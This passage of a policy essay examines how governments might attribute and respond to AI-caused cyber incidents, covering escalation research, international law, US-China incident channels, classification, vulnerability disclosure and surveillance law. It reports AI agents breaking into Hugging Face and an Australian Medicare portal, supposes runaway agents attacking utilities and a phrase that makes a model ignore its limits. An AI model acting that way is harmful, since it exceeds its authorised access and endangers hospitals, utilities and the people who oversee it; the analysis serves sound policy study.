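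On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and his staff activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. The alarm ended within minutes, when radar showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a decision.

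This case is less like an AI incident because the rocket was doing what its owners intended, and they could have explained it immediately. But both unfold quickly. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. A warning about a runaway AI agent would be just as useless if it stayed in a foreign ministry while a military cyber team was deciding how to respond.

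Malicious software called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Wi-Fi, website and ticketing of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. Technicians restored the main services by the next morning. Parts of the code resembled tools used by North Korean hackers, so some researchers initially suspected North Korea. About a month later, the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had copied a hidden marker from a North Korean program into software built with different tools. By then, American officials had told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible, and US prosecutors charged six of its officers in 2020.

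In this case someone planted the false clues deliberately, but an AI agent could leave equally misleading ones by accident. A model's country of origin is also a poor clue to who is behind an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. An investigator who found a Chinese model on Hugging Face's machines could have mistaken the company's own defence for part of the attack.

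A more recent false alarm came from an AI tool used by an intelligence analyst, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Officials then rechecked the intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst had also used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which probably made it look more reliable than it was.

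CNN's account relies on four unnamed people. One of them said the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats the episode as a possible route to human extinction. That overstates the danger, because boarding the ship might have led only to an angry protest. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China was furious, but neither side opened fire. The dispute ended after about six weeks, when Saudi and Chinese inspectors, with American advisers, searched the cargo and found none of the ingredients.

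The 2026 case is still a serious warning, because military analysts in an AI emergency might use the same kind of tool to work out who caused the blackout. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for checking what AI tools produce. A person should at least read the original evidence before anyone moves forces.

### How sure a government should be

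A simple rule connects the strength of the evidence to the seriousness of the response. Let p be the probability that the suspected state is guilty, B the benefit of responding if it is, and C the cost of responding if it is innocent. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected value of responding is pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive when:

p > C / (B + C)

For a military strike, C might be nine times B, which gives a threshold of 90%. For a minor step that is easy to reverse, such as reassigning intelligence analysts to watch that state's hackers, C might be a quarter of B, which gives a threshold of 20%.

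In the earlier invented example of investigators updating their estimates, the chance of a state attack was 50% after the network trace and 13% after the developer's logs. Moving the analysts would make sense at 50%, and they could return to their other work at 13%. A strike would not be justified at either point, because even at 50% its expected value is 0.5B − 4.5B, a loss of four times what a correct strike would gain.

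The rule leaves out the value of waiting for better evidence. Suppose the estimate is 95%, above the threshold for a strike. Striking now is worth 0.95B − 0.45B, or 0.5B. If the president will know from the logs tomorrow whether the state is guilty, waiting and striking only if it is guilty is worth 0.95B, before subtracting any loss from the delay. Waiting is better unless a day's delay would destroy nearly half the benefit. A retaliatory strike usually loses little in a day, whereas an operation to stop an attack in progress might lose all its benefit.

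Delay can also be what an attacker wants. *Red Kraken*, a CSIS war game about a Chinese campaign against American ports, measured success by how much time China could gain while the United States restored port operations. A three-day disruption could matter a lot if the army needed to ship supplies, and Washington would spend some of that time deciding whether the disruption was a signal, preparation for war or the start of one. Waiting therefore makes most sense when the government uses the time to repair the damage and strengthen its defences.

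B and C are also hard to estimate. A strike on an innocent nuclear power has a small chance of leading to a catastrophe, which could account for most of C. But a rival that knows Washington demands 90% certainty might disguise its attacks as AI accidents. Punishing such attacks later, once there is enough evidence, is a better response to that risk than lowering the threshold on the first day.

A state may also be only partly to blame. For example, its military might have released an AI agent to spy on the utility and then lost control of it. In that case, a response designed to deter a deliberate attack could be far too strong.

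### Evidence that cyber incidents seldom escalate

Research on cyber conflict gives some reason for optimism. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, concluded that cyber operations do not encourage leaders to use military force in a crisis and can give them a way out. In their survey experiments, respondents faced a military crisis and could choose from a wide range of responses. They used cyber options more often to calm the conflict than to escalate it. The Institute for Defense Analyses notes that the conclusion also draws on the researchers' study of how rival states had used cyber operations.

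A survey of the American public by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider is closer to the power-company case. Schneider's slides (NSI, 2018) describe nine scenarios for an attack on a US power plant, which varied both the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the harm (from economic damage to loss of life). This design separates the effect of the weapon from the effect of the damage. Kreps and Schneider found that people were less willing to retaliate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same harm. But the respondents did not have generals asking them for a decision.

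For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a war game with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a way into its opponent's nuclear command networks and whether its own networks had a weakness. Overconfidence tempted teams with a way in to attack the opponent's nuclear forces more aggressively. This was a greater danger than fear, since players who feared for their own networks did not rush to strike first. However, weaknesses in their own networks did encourage some teams to automate nuclear decisions or hand them to lower-level commanders, which could make an accidental launch more likely.

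That finding suggests that being unsure who caused the blackout may do less harm than confidently blaming the wrong party, especially if Cyber Command can offer the president a ready-made way to retaliate.

The calm record of cyber operations may also depend on conditions that a crisis would change. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) identifies four mechanisms, including a "pressure release" that lets states compete without bloodshed and a "spark" that sets off a conflict. It argues for studying how cyber operations escalate under particular political conditions. An intrusion that both governments would tolerate in a quiet year could look like an opening attack during a confrontation over Taiwan. In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a researcher says there is plenty of data on cyber operations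 alone but little on how they interact with nuclear weapons, and warns against filling the gap with analogies to Pearl Harbor.

### Incidents that nobody ordered

It is unclear how far these results apply to an AI acting on its own. The record has been calm partly because cyberattacks usually do less physical damage than bombs, as War on the Rocks points out, so victims can tolerate them. That should help in an AI incident too. A leader who wants to avoid a fight could also truthfully say that perhaps nobody ordered the attack.

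But some of the restraint in past cases came from the attackers. A government that hacks a rival can choose a target that will embarrass the rival without killing anyone, and can stop if the response looks dangerous. An undirected agent would not choose its targets to keep a rivalry under control. It might take down a hospital or enter a missile-warning network because a password happened to work there, and nobody in the accused government could stop it.

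A crisis also tends to calm down when both sides make concessions. An innocent state can't promise to stop an attack it isn't making, and the continuing attack would look like defiance. If the United States then hacked that state as a warning, the warning might not work. Schneider's slides reported no evidence from war games that cyber operations send effective signals, partly because the target struggles to connect the action with its effects.

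The surveys also asked about retaliation, which assumes there is someone to retaliate against. RAND's exercises came closer to the real problem, and their players leaned towards aggressive action. This suggests a higher risk of escalation than the surveys do, though four discussion groups are weak evidence. The research supports confidence that a single cyber incident will not start a war, but it gives much less assurance about an undirected agent that keeps spreading while two governments are already close to fighting.

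### What international law requires

The UN Charter's right of self-defence depends on an "armed attack", and in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as one. The United States takes the broader view that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence. A blackout that killed nobody would probably not meet the court's test. Even after an armed attack, the response must be necessary and proportionate.

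The court also put the burden of proof on the state that used force. In the Oil Platforms case (2003), the United States argued that it had attacked Iranian platforms in self-defence, after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The judges found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine highly suggestive but not conclusive, and therefore insufficient. They set no percentage, but a 50% chance that the accused state was responsible would clearly not meet their standard.

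No general treaty requires a government to publish its evidence before responding. But in 2015, a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed in a UN report that states should substantiate their accusations, and that activity coming from a state's territory may not be enough reason to blame that state. The second point applies to the servers in the power-company case.

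A wronged state can take countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling a government server used to attack it. It may aim them only at the state responsible. If it targets the wrong state, it breaks the law itself, and an honest mistake is not a full defence.

A state can also have duties over harm it did not cause. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about whether this is a binding rule for computer networks or only good practice. If it is binding, Washington has a good reason to tell the rival about the servers as soon as it can, because the duty applies only if the rival knows about the misuse. The rival would then have to act or explain why it wouldn't,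 though a refusal would not turn the blackout into an armed attack.

The United States could have the same duty when an American company's agent causes harm abroad. That duty may have applied to the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, but only if the American government knew about it.

The law is least settled when nobody directed the agent. States are responsible for their own officials and for people acting under their direction or control. That responsibility would probably extend to a military agent that exceeded its orders, but not to a private customer's runaway agent. A state facing a grave and imminent danger can sometimes plead necessity if breaking a duty to another state is the only way to stop the danger. The plea doesn't require anyone to have done wrong, so it might cover disabling a copy of the agent on a foreign server. The conditions are strict, and the United States would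 have a stronger case if it had first asked the other government to disable the copy.

### Hotlines and careful statements

A hotline lets one government ask another about an incident before accusing it. In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that the US or China could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports his worry that one country's automated AI defences might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. In the same dialogue, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's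 nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

The United States and China have moved quickly by diplomatic standards. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed only that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations.

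After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents in nearly identical statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

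The channel was still mostly a plan in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the 10th that it would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had not said publicly which incidents would count, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, and they had not announced a date for that month's talks.

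In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings to agree on definitions, exchange information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model the meetings on an existing forum where the U.S. and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea, and would add groups of technical, industry and cybersecurity officials. The reviews could be the most valuable part, because each side would learn what the other had believed during the incident and why.

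A hotline also fails if the other side doesn't answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. A guilty government could also use the line to lie, so a claim that an incident was accidental should come with evidence. A joint investigation can provide it, as in the search of the Yinhe. OpenAI and Hugging Face also investigated their incident together, but two rival governments would share less. They could start with the agent's commands and the affected servers, and leave out intelligence sources.

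Quick disclosure by the developer would help even more, because it could clear the accused state before forces move. Until then, an official statement can be useful without naming a culprit. In the power-company case, it might say that an AI agent disrupted the controls, that its traffic passed through several countries, that the government does not yet know whether anyone directed it, and that the next update will come at six o'clock. Officials should avoid the word "attack", because taking it back would look like weakness or a cover-up.

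The American side also has to decide who speaks. Bessent is the public face of the AI talks, while the planned memorandum would connect the armed forces. During the blackout, the Treasury might tell Beijing that the cause was unknown while a military officer warned it to stop. CISA and the FBI would know most about the utility, but neither has a publicly announced role in the new channel. To avoid contradictory messages, the lead agencies could agree on one text that includes the FBI's current level of confidence before anyone uses either channel.

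## How secrecy affects a response led by intelligence agencies

Agencies can agree on one public text only if everyone drafting it is allowed to read the evidence. When an intelligence agency leads, much of that evidence is secret, so secrecy rules limit who can help.

### How information becomes classified

President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, which no later president appears to have replaced, sets the basic rules for classifying information. An authorised official can classify information if its release could harm national security and it falls into a listed category, such as intelligence sources or weaknesses in infrastructure. The level depends on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials may not classify something to hide a crime or a mistake, or to avoid embarrassment.

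Most classified documents never go through that decision, because their writers drew on something already classified and had to carry over its markings. A summary of the blackout that borrows one sentence from a Top Secret intercept is Top Secret as a whole, although its writer must mark each paragraph separately.

The government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. The utility's copies of its network records therefore stay unclassified. But if the NSA combines those records with an intercept, the utility may be unable to read the resulting analysis of its computers because it is classified.

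Reading classified information requires a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a "need to know" the particular information. Agencies also divide the most sensitive intelligence into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, who normally have to read it in a specially secured room. A general with a Top Secret clearance can therefore still lack access to the most useful intelligence.

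Under the 2009 order, an agency that receives a secret may usually pass it to another agency whose staff meet those conditions. The originator can prevent this by marking the document "originator controlled", which requires recipients to ask before sharing it or quoting it in their own reports. Intelligence from an ally also comes with the ally's conditions.

### One warning, followed to the control room

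Suppose that a day before the blackout, an ally tells the NSA that agents running on a particular commercial model are breaking into power companies through an unknown flaw in a remote-access product. The companies' engineers need to know which product to disconnect and which addresses to block, but not how the ally found out. The times below are guesses.

| Stage | Cause of delay | Time | What shortens it |
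|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the report | Reviewers check wording and markings | 2–6 hours | Drafting an unclassified version first |
| Permission to share | The ally must agree | Hours to days | Terms agreed in advance |
| Reaching CISA | Only staff in the compartment can open it | 1–2 hours | An approved officer always on duty |
| Finding a reader at the utility | Few staff have clearances | Months for a new one | A one-day clearance |
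| Holding the briefing | The nearest secure room may be in another city | Half a day | An FBI field office with a secure video link |
| Acting on it | Those briefed cannot explain the order to colleagues | Hours | Instructions that anyone may read |

A standard practice among intelligence agencies is to print a less secret version of a report below a "tear line", so that the recipient can detach it and pass it on. A 2013 executive order also required agencies to produce unclassified reports of cyber threats to specific targets and to speed up security clearances for infrastructure staff.

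A one-day clearance lets officials brief someone and then end their access. Reuters reported that in 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances and told them at its field offices who was attacking their banks' websites. In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 also lets an agency head disclose classified information, including originator-controlled information, to people who would not normally qualify for access, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country.

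Classified briefings usually go to executives, who then cannot tell their engineers why they want something switched off. Unclassified instructions avoid that problem but can be too vague. A utility might hesitate to cut remote access to hundreds of substations because of a two-line alert, particularly if it receives several alerts a week. The government should therefore state in the unclassified version how confident it is and what will probably happen if the utility does nothing.

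If that version is written first and the ally has already given permission, the warning might reach the engineers in three or four hours. Otherwise, it could easily arrive after the power goes out.

The engineers also have to report their findings back. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat data, but it expired in September 2025. Brown reports in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* that Congress later revived it retroactively for one year. Constantin reported in November that it was due to lapse again within weeks. A company lawyer who is unsure whether the protection still applies may hold the data back.

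### Clearing outside experts

The government would also want outside AI specialists to read the secret evidence. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined how long it takes to bring them in.

| Step | Time estimate in the study |
|---|---|
| Hiring through the faster federal routes | 3–6 months |
| Secret clearance | Several months |
| Top Secret clearance with access to compartments | At least 6 months, often a year or more |
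| Moving an existing clearance between agencies | Sometimes weeks or months |
| Ordering work under a contract already in place | Weeks, or up to 2 months |

An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work. Foreign citizens, who make up a large share of the AI experts in the United States, cannot get clearances, although officials can sometimes arrange limited access for them. Agencies also differ in how much past drug use they tolerate.

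Conflict-of-interest law creates another difficulty. It is a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that directly affects their own finances, and AI researchers often hold shares in their employer. In the power-company case, the engineer who knows the model best probably couldn't join the government's team without a waiver. It would be simpler for that engineer to help as the developer's representative, with government staff checking the work.

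The study's main remedy is to hire people and give them security clearances before a crisis. Agencies could take them on as "zero-hour" staff, who keep their ordinary jobs until the agency calls them. A national reserve corps would do this on a larger scale and add regular joint exercises. Temporary government employees can serve up to 130 days a year and keep drawing their usual salary, which should make joining more attractive.

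The estimates come partly from interviews with practitioners and describe normal procedure, so a determined president could probably get some of the work done faster. But hurried vetting is risky when the newcomers would see the country's most sensitive intelligence, and a spy could use an AI emergency as an opportunity to volunteer.

### The case for secrecy

A secret source can be more useful than public help. In 2014, according to the newspaper de Volkskrant, Dutch intelligence officers had access to the network of a Russian hacking group. When the group attacked the US State Department, Dutch warnings helped the American defenders track it in real time. If the US government had revealed how it knew, the Russians would have cut off the Dutch access, and the Dutch would have had good reason to withhold their next discovery.

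Secrecy can also keep a dangerous capability from spreading. If investigators learn how a user got a model to attack a power grid and publish the method, others could copy it within hours. Defenders move much more slowly. Two senators warned in a November letter to the director of national intelligence that testing and installing available fixes can take weeks or months, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026).

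Public updates can also help an opponent adapt, even if no person is behind the incident. An AI agent with internet access might learn from these updates which passwords and addresses responders have blocked, then try others.

Some secrets are kept only for a set period. Anthropic kept more than 99% of the flaws found by its Mythos model private while it worked with about 40 companies that had early access, according to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*. The first disclosures were due between July and September 2026. Anthropic also published a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that it could later prove what it knew and when without revealing anything useful to an attacker. An intelligence agency could publish a fingerprint of its assessment of a dangerous model, so that a later inquiry could check whether anyone had altered the assessment.

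### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can keep information from other parts of the government as well as from outsiders. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks, said most of its members felt the attack could have been prevented if the FBI, the CIA and other intelligence agencies had been talking to each other. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* describes the changes that followed, including a director of national intelligence and a centre that combines terrorism intelligence from every agency. Sharing information more widely also made it easier to leak. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, leaked a huge collection of diplomatic cables from a network that many agencies could use.

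Secrecy harms people outside the government more directly. If officials know that an AI agent is moving between utilities but say nothing, a hospital won't know to test its generators and a family won't know to charge a ventilator's spare battery. If intelligence agencies learn that someone faces an intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping, a 2015 directive requires them to warn that person. It is unclear whether harm from an AI agent that no one is directing would count as intentional.

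Errors also last longer when few people can see them. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face corrected its public account of the July intrusion at least twice that month. One correction clarified that the maintainers of the ExploitGym project had played no part in OpenAI's deployment. If the account had been classified, the maintainers might never have learned that they needed to clear their names.

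Secrecy can also block later inquiry. After an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued, and the government refused to hand over the accident report, claiming it contained military secrets. The Supreme Court accepted this claim in United States v. Reynolds (1953) without reading the report. When the families finally obtained it around 2000, it described maintenance failures and, in their view, contained no real secrets, but the courts declined to reopen the case. An agency whose own AI agent had caused a blackout could make the same claim about the agent's logs.

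Members of Congress can see more classified information than judges usually do, but they often cannot disclose it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) puts the details of the committee's budget recommendations in a classified annex, part of which has the force of law.

Intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep sources and attack methods secret, but only weak reasons to withhold the fact that an incident is happening or advice on what people should do about it. They could release that information while leading a response, but their staff face punishment for revealing too much and rarely for revealing too little. A civilian lead with access to the secrets would be more likely to push for a public warning.

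### Disclosing or keeping a software flaw

The US government already weighs secrecy against public safety through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which applies when an agency finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. The agency can report the flaw so that the maker can fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. According to *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026), the process arose partly because the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws were too dangerous to keep secret.

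The White House published the charter in 2017 and put the National Security Council in charge of judging the public interest, as reported in Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. It works in these steps:

1. The agency sends the flaw and its recommendation to a secretariat at the NSA, which tells the other member agencies within one business day.
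2. Those agencies have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, a review board tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. A losing agency can appeal to the National Security Council.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the maker normally hears within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board looks again after a year.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an opponent is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the intelligence the flaw could produce and asks whether another method would work as well. Agreements with allies or companies can exempt a flaw from review.

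In the best-known failure, which predates the charter, the NSA reportedly used a Windows flaw for more than five years before someone stole the tool built on it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry malware used the same flaw to disrupt British hospitals. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw earlier, organisations would have had years to install a fix instead of two months.

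AI weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret because others are more likely to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. If AI searches raised that rate to a hypothetical 10% a month, only 28% (0.9¹²) would remain secret after a year, and an annual review would be far too slow.

The volume of flaws is also changing. The government says it disclosed 39 through the process in 2023. Anthropic alone has reported more than 23,000 AI-found flaws through Project Glasswing, and only 126 had led to entries in the public catalogue when VulnCheck counted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Private findings don't go before the government's board, but an agency using similar models could find more flaws than the board can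 review. The new federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, may help organisations decide what to patch first, though experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government had oversold it.

### An equivalent for dangerous model behaviour

No comparable public process exists for dangerous behaviour in an AI model. Suppose NSA testers found that a certain phrase made a popular model ignore its limits and attack any network it could reach. A review board could ask many of the questions it asks about software, but some answers would differ.

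A developer that runs the model on its own servers might block the phrase within hours. If the model is open-weight, nobody can recall the copies, so publishing the phrase would help attackers for as long as people used those copies. The board might instead warn infrastructure companies to remove the model without telling them why.

The NSA might also want to keep the phrase secret, because a rival's military could be using the same model. But American companies use foreign models too, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July intrusion, and secrecy would leave them exposed.

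The board would also have to ask whether someone has to trigger the behaviour. A software flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, but a model might attack a utility without anyone asking it to. Secrecy would not protect anyone from such a model, so the intelligence value of keeping the behaviour secret would have to be enormous to justify the risk.

A sensible process would tell the developer within hours by default and use the review only to decide how much to tell everyone else. It would need the Commerce Department's model evaluators and a representative of utilities and hospitals, and it should re-examine each secret after a few weeks. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents, which could supply the board with cases.

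### Fast and slow disclosure

In December 2020 the security company FireEye found that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which thousands of organisations used. The intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers, had gone unnoticed for months. FireEye published technical details on 13 December, and CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected products that night. With those details, other victims could check their networks the next morning.

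Hugging Face was similarly open. It reported its intrusion to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI was slower. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the weekend of the attack, and Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, relays a report that OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done until well after the FBI knew of the intrusion. Some of the delay therefore occurred because OpenAI did not know what had happened, and no disclosure rule would have prevented that part.

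In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the breach in August and wrote to a general Australian government email inbox on 10 September.

These cases favour publishing quickly, but they are not a fair test. Hugging Face had contained the attack before it published, and FireEye could describe the malicious code without exposing a spy. A government that is still watching an intruder has more to lose by publishing. Publishing quickly also doesn't guarantee a full account. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident but limited them to events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Other evidence traced the agents' activity back to May.

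### The Cyber Safety Review Board

For three years the United States had a body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, that could look beyond a company's own account. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 on President Biden's orders, and CISA managed and funded it, MeriTalk reports. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, compares the board loosely to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Its 20 members came from government and industry, according to Total Telecom's *Senators push Homeland Security to reinstate Cyber Safety Review Board*.

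The board's 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service shows how a public inquiry can help correct the public account of an incident. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the intruders got a crucial digital key. Two months later, it told the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it took another four months and repeated questions from the board before it corrected the explanation publicly. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. However, the board had no power to subpoena evidence, so it relied on cooperation. Some of its members worked for Microsoft's competitors, so it also relied on members standing aside.

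In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board. In a memo that also ended several other advisory committees, the acting homeland security secretary cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). The dismissals halted the board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies (SC Media's *Trump's disbanding of Cyber Safety Review Board draws ire*). Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) argues that the loss deprives Congress of information it needs for oversight. Four Democratic senators asked the department to restore the board that May (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), but it does not appear to have returned.

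Several members of Congress now want a replacement. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's proposal for a five-member board that could subpoena witnesses and investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure. The board would also study near misses. It would not assign legal blame, which should make engineers more willing to talk. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a separate bipartisan proposal. A House bill would make companies preserve model weights and other records for investigators, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu).

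Preserved records and subpoena power would let a new board get evidence from a reluctant developer. But an intelligence agency that led the response could still give the board its files and forbid it to publish their contents. Congress could require an unclassified report within a fixed time that lists the subjects left out, and let someone outside the agency decide disputes over what must stay secret.

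## Limits on intelligence monitoring of domestic networks

An intelligence agency leading the response to an AI emergency would also need information it doesn't yet have. Much of it is on American companies' computers, mixed with data about people who have nothing to do with the incident. In the power-company case, responders would want three kinds of information.

| Data | What it could show | Main law |
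|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Where the agent is and which utility it is trying next | Wiretap Act |
| Cloud records | Who rented the account, and what is on the machines | Stored Communications Act |
| Users' conversations with the model | Whether anyone asked for the attack, and whether other customers are asking for something similar | Probably the Stored Communications Act |

### The rules for each kind of data

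The Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, usually requires the government to get a warrant before it searches something a person reasonably expects to be private. Courts long held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a company. But in Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court said police needed a warrant to get a week of a phone's location records. The Court has not ruled on conversations with an AI model. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so judges would probably treat those conversations more like emails than phone bills.

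The Wiretap Act of 1968 makes it a crime to intercept the contents of a communication in transit, unless a judge has approved it or an exception applies. A separate statute sets looser rules for collecting the source and destination addresses of traffic.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers data held by companies that serve the public. Investigators can get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of messages. Lawyers can dispute whether the Act covers AI developers, since Congress wrote it decades before modern chatbots, but investigators who want to use the evidence at trial should assume that it does.

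The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) requires a special court's approval for most electronic surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Congress passed it in 1978 after learning that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents (Goitein, 2026).

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs most intelligence collection abroad and doesn't require a court order for it. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review note on surveillance and AI, agencies that target Americans under the order must follow rules approved by the attorney general and use the least intrusive means possible.

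The Defense Department's version of those rules is Manual 5240.01, which binds the NSA. It lets defence intelligence staff deliberately collect information about Americans only for an authorised mission and for listed reasons. One reason is a threat to someone's safety, if the threat has a foreign connection or a life is in imminent danger. A blackout that endangered patients on ventilators might meet that test, whoever caused it. Staff can generally keep the information for up to five years while they decide whether they need it. An older directive covers the department's non-intelligence units and normally requires them to destroy information about people outside the department within 90 days. Neither document lets the military ignore the statutes above.

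### The lawful routes

The quickest route is the owner's consent. The electricity company can let CISA or the FBI watch traffic to and from its own machines and can hand over its own records, but it cannot consent to monitoring of anyone else's computers.

The Wiretap Act's exception for computer trespassers also lets investigators intercept an intruder's communications on a computer without a warrant if the computer's owner agrees. They must be conducting a lawful investigation, have reason to think the communications are relevant to it, and avoid intercepting anyone else's. The exception doesn't cover anyone known to have a contract with the computer's owner for access to it. In the power-company case, whoever sent the agent is an intruder at the utility but a paying customer of the cloud provider, so the exception would probably apply only at the utility.

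The cloud provider and the developer can also volunteer data in an emergency. The danger-to-life test for customer records also applies to message contents, but a provider may disclose only communications that relate to the emergency. The developer could send the FBI everything the agent's user typed, but not a week of other users' conversations. The Act doesn't say when the government must delete what it receives. It requires an annual report to Congress on message contents volunteered to the Justice Department, but not on those volunteered to the NSA or CISA.

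If a company refuses to hand over records, the FBI can ask a judge for a warrant, which may take only a few hours in an emergency. In the meantime, it can require the company to preserve the records for 90 days without a judge's approval. Intercepting messages as they travel requires a stricter court order, for which investigators must show that ordinary methods have failed or would not work. In some emergencies, including those that put lives at risk, senior Justice Department officials can approve the interception first and apply to a judge within 48 hours.

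The last route is a foreign-intelligence order. Under Title I of FISA, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target is using the account or place to be monitored. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance immediately, but must inform a judge and apply for an order within seven days. The attorney general can also approve some surveillance for up to a year without an order. That power mainly covers communications channels that only foreign powers use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). It would therefore not cover a cloud account that anyone could rent.

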